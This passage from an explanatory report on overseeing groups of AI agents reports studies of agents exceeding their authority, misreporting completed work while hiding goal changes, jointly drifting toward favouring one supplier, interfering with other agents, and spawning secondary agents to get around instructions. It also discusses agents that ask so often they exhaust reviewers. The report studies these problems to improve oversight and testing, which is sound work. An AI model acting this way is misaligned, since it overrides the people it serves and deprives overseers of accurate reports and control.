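The orchestrator relies on the delivery agent to monitor the helper instead of monitoring it directly. Tomašev and colleagues say a trusted third party should certify the delivery agent's ability to do this. This keeps monitoring manageable and can protect confidential information, since each agent reports only what the next one needs. It also makes clear which agent failed to catch a mistake.

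However, the signature establishes who wrote the report, not whether it is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues give an example of a report that lists a subtask as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. An agent that had changed its goal without disclosing it could produce the same report. Requiring each agent to state which version of the goal record it followed, and to list any departures from it, would help when an agent is working from an outdated version, although an agent unaware of its own drift would still not report it.

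Each report also summarises the one below it, so details can be lost on the way up, as they can in a handoff. If the helper reports that it could not read a tenth of the records, but the delivery agent reports only that the transcription is complete, the orchestrator will be too confident in the figures. The original reports need to remain available to anyone who investigates.

Checking agents individually can also miss a change of goal that appears only in their combined work. Suppose the price agent emphasises one supplier's discounts, the delivery agent chooses a period when that supplier had few delays, and the writing agent puts the supplier's strengths in the introduction. A reviewer might accept each choice separately, yet together they turn a comparison into an argument for one supplier. Tomašev and colleagues note that the purpose of a deliberately harmful job may likewise become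 apparent only when someone combines the results of its subtasks.

Someone therefore has to examine the group's work as a whole. For the supplier report, a reviewer who had not seen the agents' discussions could compare the finished document with the original request and check whether the agents had treated all five suppliers alike. A reviewer can also follow related messages and task assignments across the group to find where a change began. This takes more work than checking each agent's report, and it is most useful before the group hands over its result, while the firm can still correct it.

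### Training agents to stay within scope and to ask

Fewer bad changes would reach reviewers if agents recognised the limits of their tasks. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy on which a level 2 agent can carry out a well-defined subtask independently, and a level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. They place their OpenClaw agents at level 2 because the agents did not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners.

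Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authority. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and made sure that an agent could finish each task within its authority. They ran each task with every combination of four models, three kinds of scaffolding and two levels of reasoning effort. The agent did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

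More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Malicious instructions did not explain most of the failures either. In matched comparisons, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Training agents only to resist attacks would leave much of the problem in place.

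Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. If every run belongs to one of these groups, agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Asking may have prevented some unauthorised actions, but agents may also have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep. The simulated user answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy manager would do less reliably.

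It is unclear whether more capable models are better at staying within scope. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on tasks that offered both an acceptable method and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Across 25,207 runs, more capable models overstepped more often, and the most capable group did so at rates of 43% to 61%. Seemingly in contrast, Kanchi found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent in 100 episodes, whereas earlier models did so in nine out of ten.

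These results may be compatible. When agents refused in Kanchi's experiment, they mostly cited harm to the other agent rather than the limits of the assignment. Training may have taught the newer models to avoid hurting others without teaching them to respect a boundary when crossing it looks harmless. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since agents overstepped slightly more often when no direct harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). The writing agent's recommendation would be an overstep that looks harmless.

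Training should therefore include cases where an unauthorised change would be useful and do no obvious damage, and cases where the agent should go ahead without asking. Without the second kind, developers could produce an agent that asks about everything and exhausts its reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough in context that they should question it. This is reasonable, but it requires judgement that agents failed to show in about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' runs.

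A developer can also withhold a model that doesn't meet the standard. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Tests of whether a model can finish a job might not have revealed this.

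### Testing the group before deployment

Because agents that behave well alone can misbehave together, the firm should also test them as a group. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The furniture maker could begin with copies of old purchasing records, then let the agents prepare a real report that a person checks line by line, and only later send the agents' reports to the committee.

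The firm could give the group an impossible subtask, a missing file and a reason to swap work. It could then check whether the agents asked for approval for each change and whether the task list still showed the true owners. It could also run the same job with a single agent as a baseline. If the single agent only made the comparison it was assigned but the group regularly added recommendations, the cause would probably be how the agents worked together.

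The details of a test can change its result considerably. Kanchi varied whether agents had a competitive reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain. The tool for interfering was always available, but none of the three models interfered in any condition where the list omitted that action. When all three factors were present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 52 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. A firm that tested only one version of its software could therefore conclude that its agents were safe, then cause them to interfere by changing the list of actions. The finding also suggests that listing "request a change" among an agent's options might make it more likely to ask, although Kanchi did not test this.

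Syed and colleagues propose decision gates throughout development and use, where developers would have to present suitable evidence before continuing. The requirements would be stricter where failures would be harder to reverse. For example, a group of agents might need to pass its swap and stop tests before it could work with live accounts. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

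Tests before deployment also need a follow-up, because simulations leave out much of what happens in ordinary use. According to ITWeb, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which deployed systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. In some, an agent created secondary agents to get around its instructions. These incidents provide realistic cases for the next round of tests, but the figures don't give a failure rate, because people are more likely to share surprising conversations than dull ones.

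### Legal and standards requirements

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules of the three jurisdictions considered here. Most of the oversight duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The systems must record events automatically. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

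These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The supplier report would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not specify when one agent may pass a task to another or which changes of goal need approval. The Act does not require a goal record or a change log, but a firm could use them to help meet the duties on oversight and record-keeping.

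In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define who is responsible for overseeing an AI system and to document how that oversight is carried out. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Standards on those subjects could make it easier to trace a task to its principal, especially when agents from different companies work together.

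Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary, but it deals with agents directly. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, keep people accountable for them and define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before an irreversible action. This is closer to the procedure described above. A firm following the framework would still have to decide whether a reversible change, such as a new recommendation in a report, needs a checkpoint.

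Other laws can apply even where no rule deals specifically with AI agents. Cao and colleagues link the unauthorised actions in their benchmark to legal provisions in four jurisdictions, mainly on privacy and information security. If the delivery agent opened personal records without authorisation, the furniture maker might be held responsible for a data breach even if its agents had agreed to the swap. A log would at least help the firm explain what happened.
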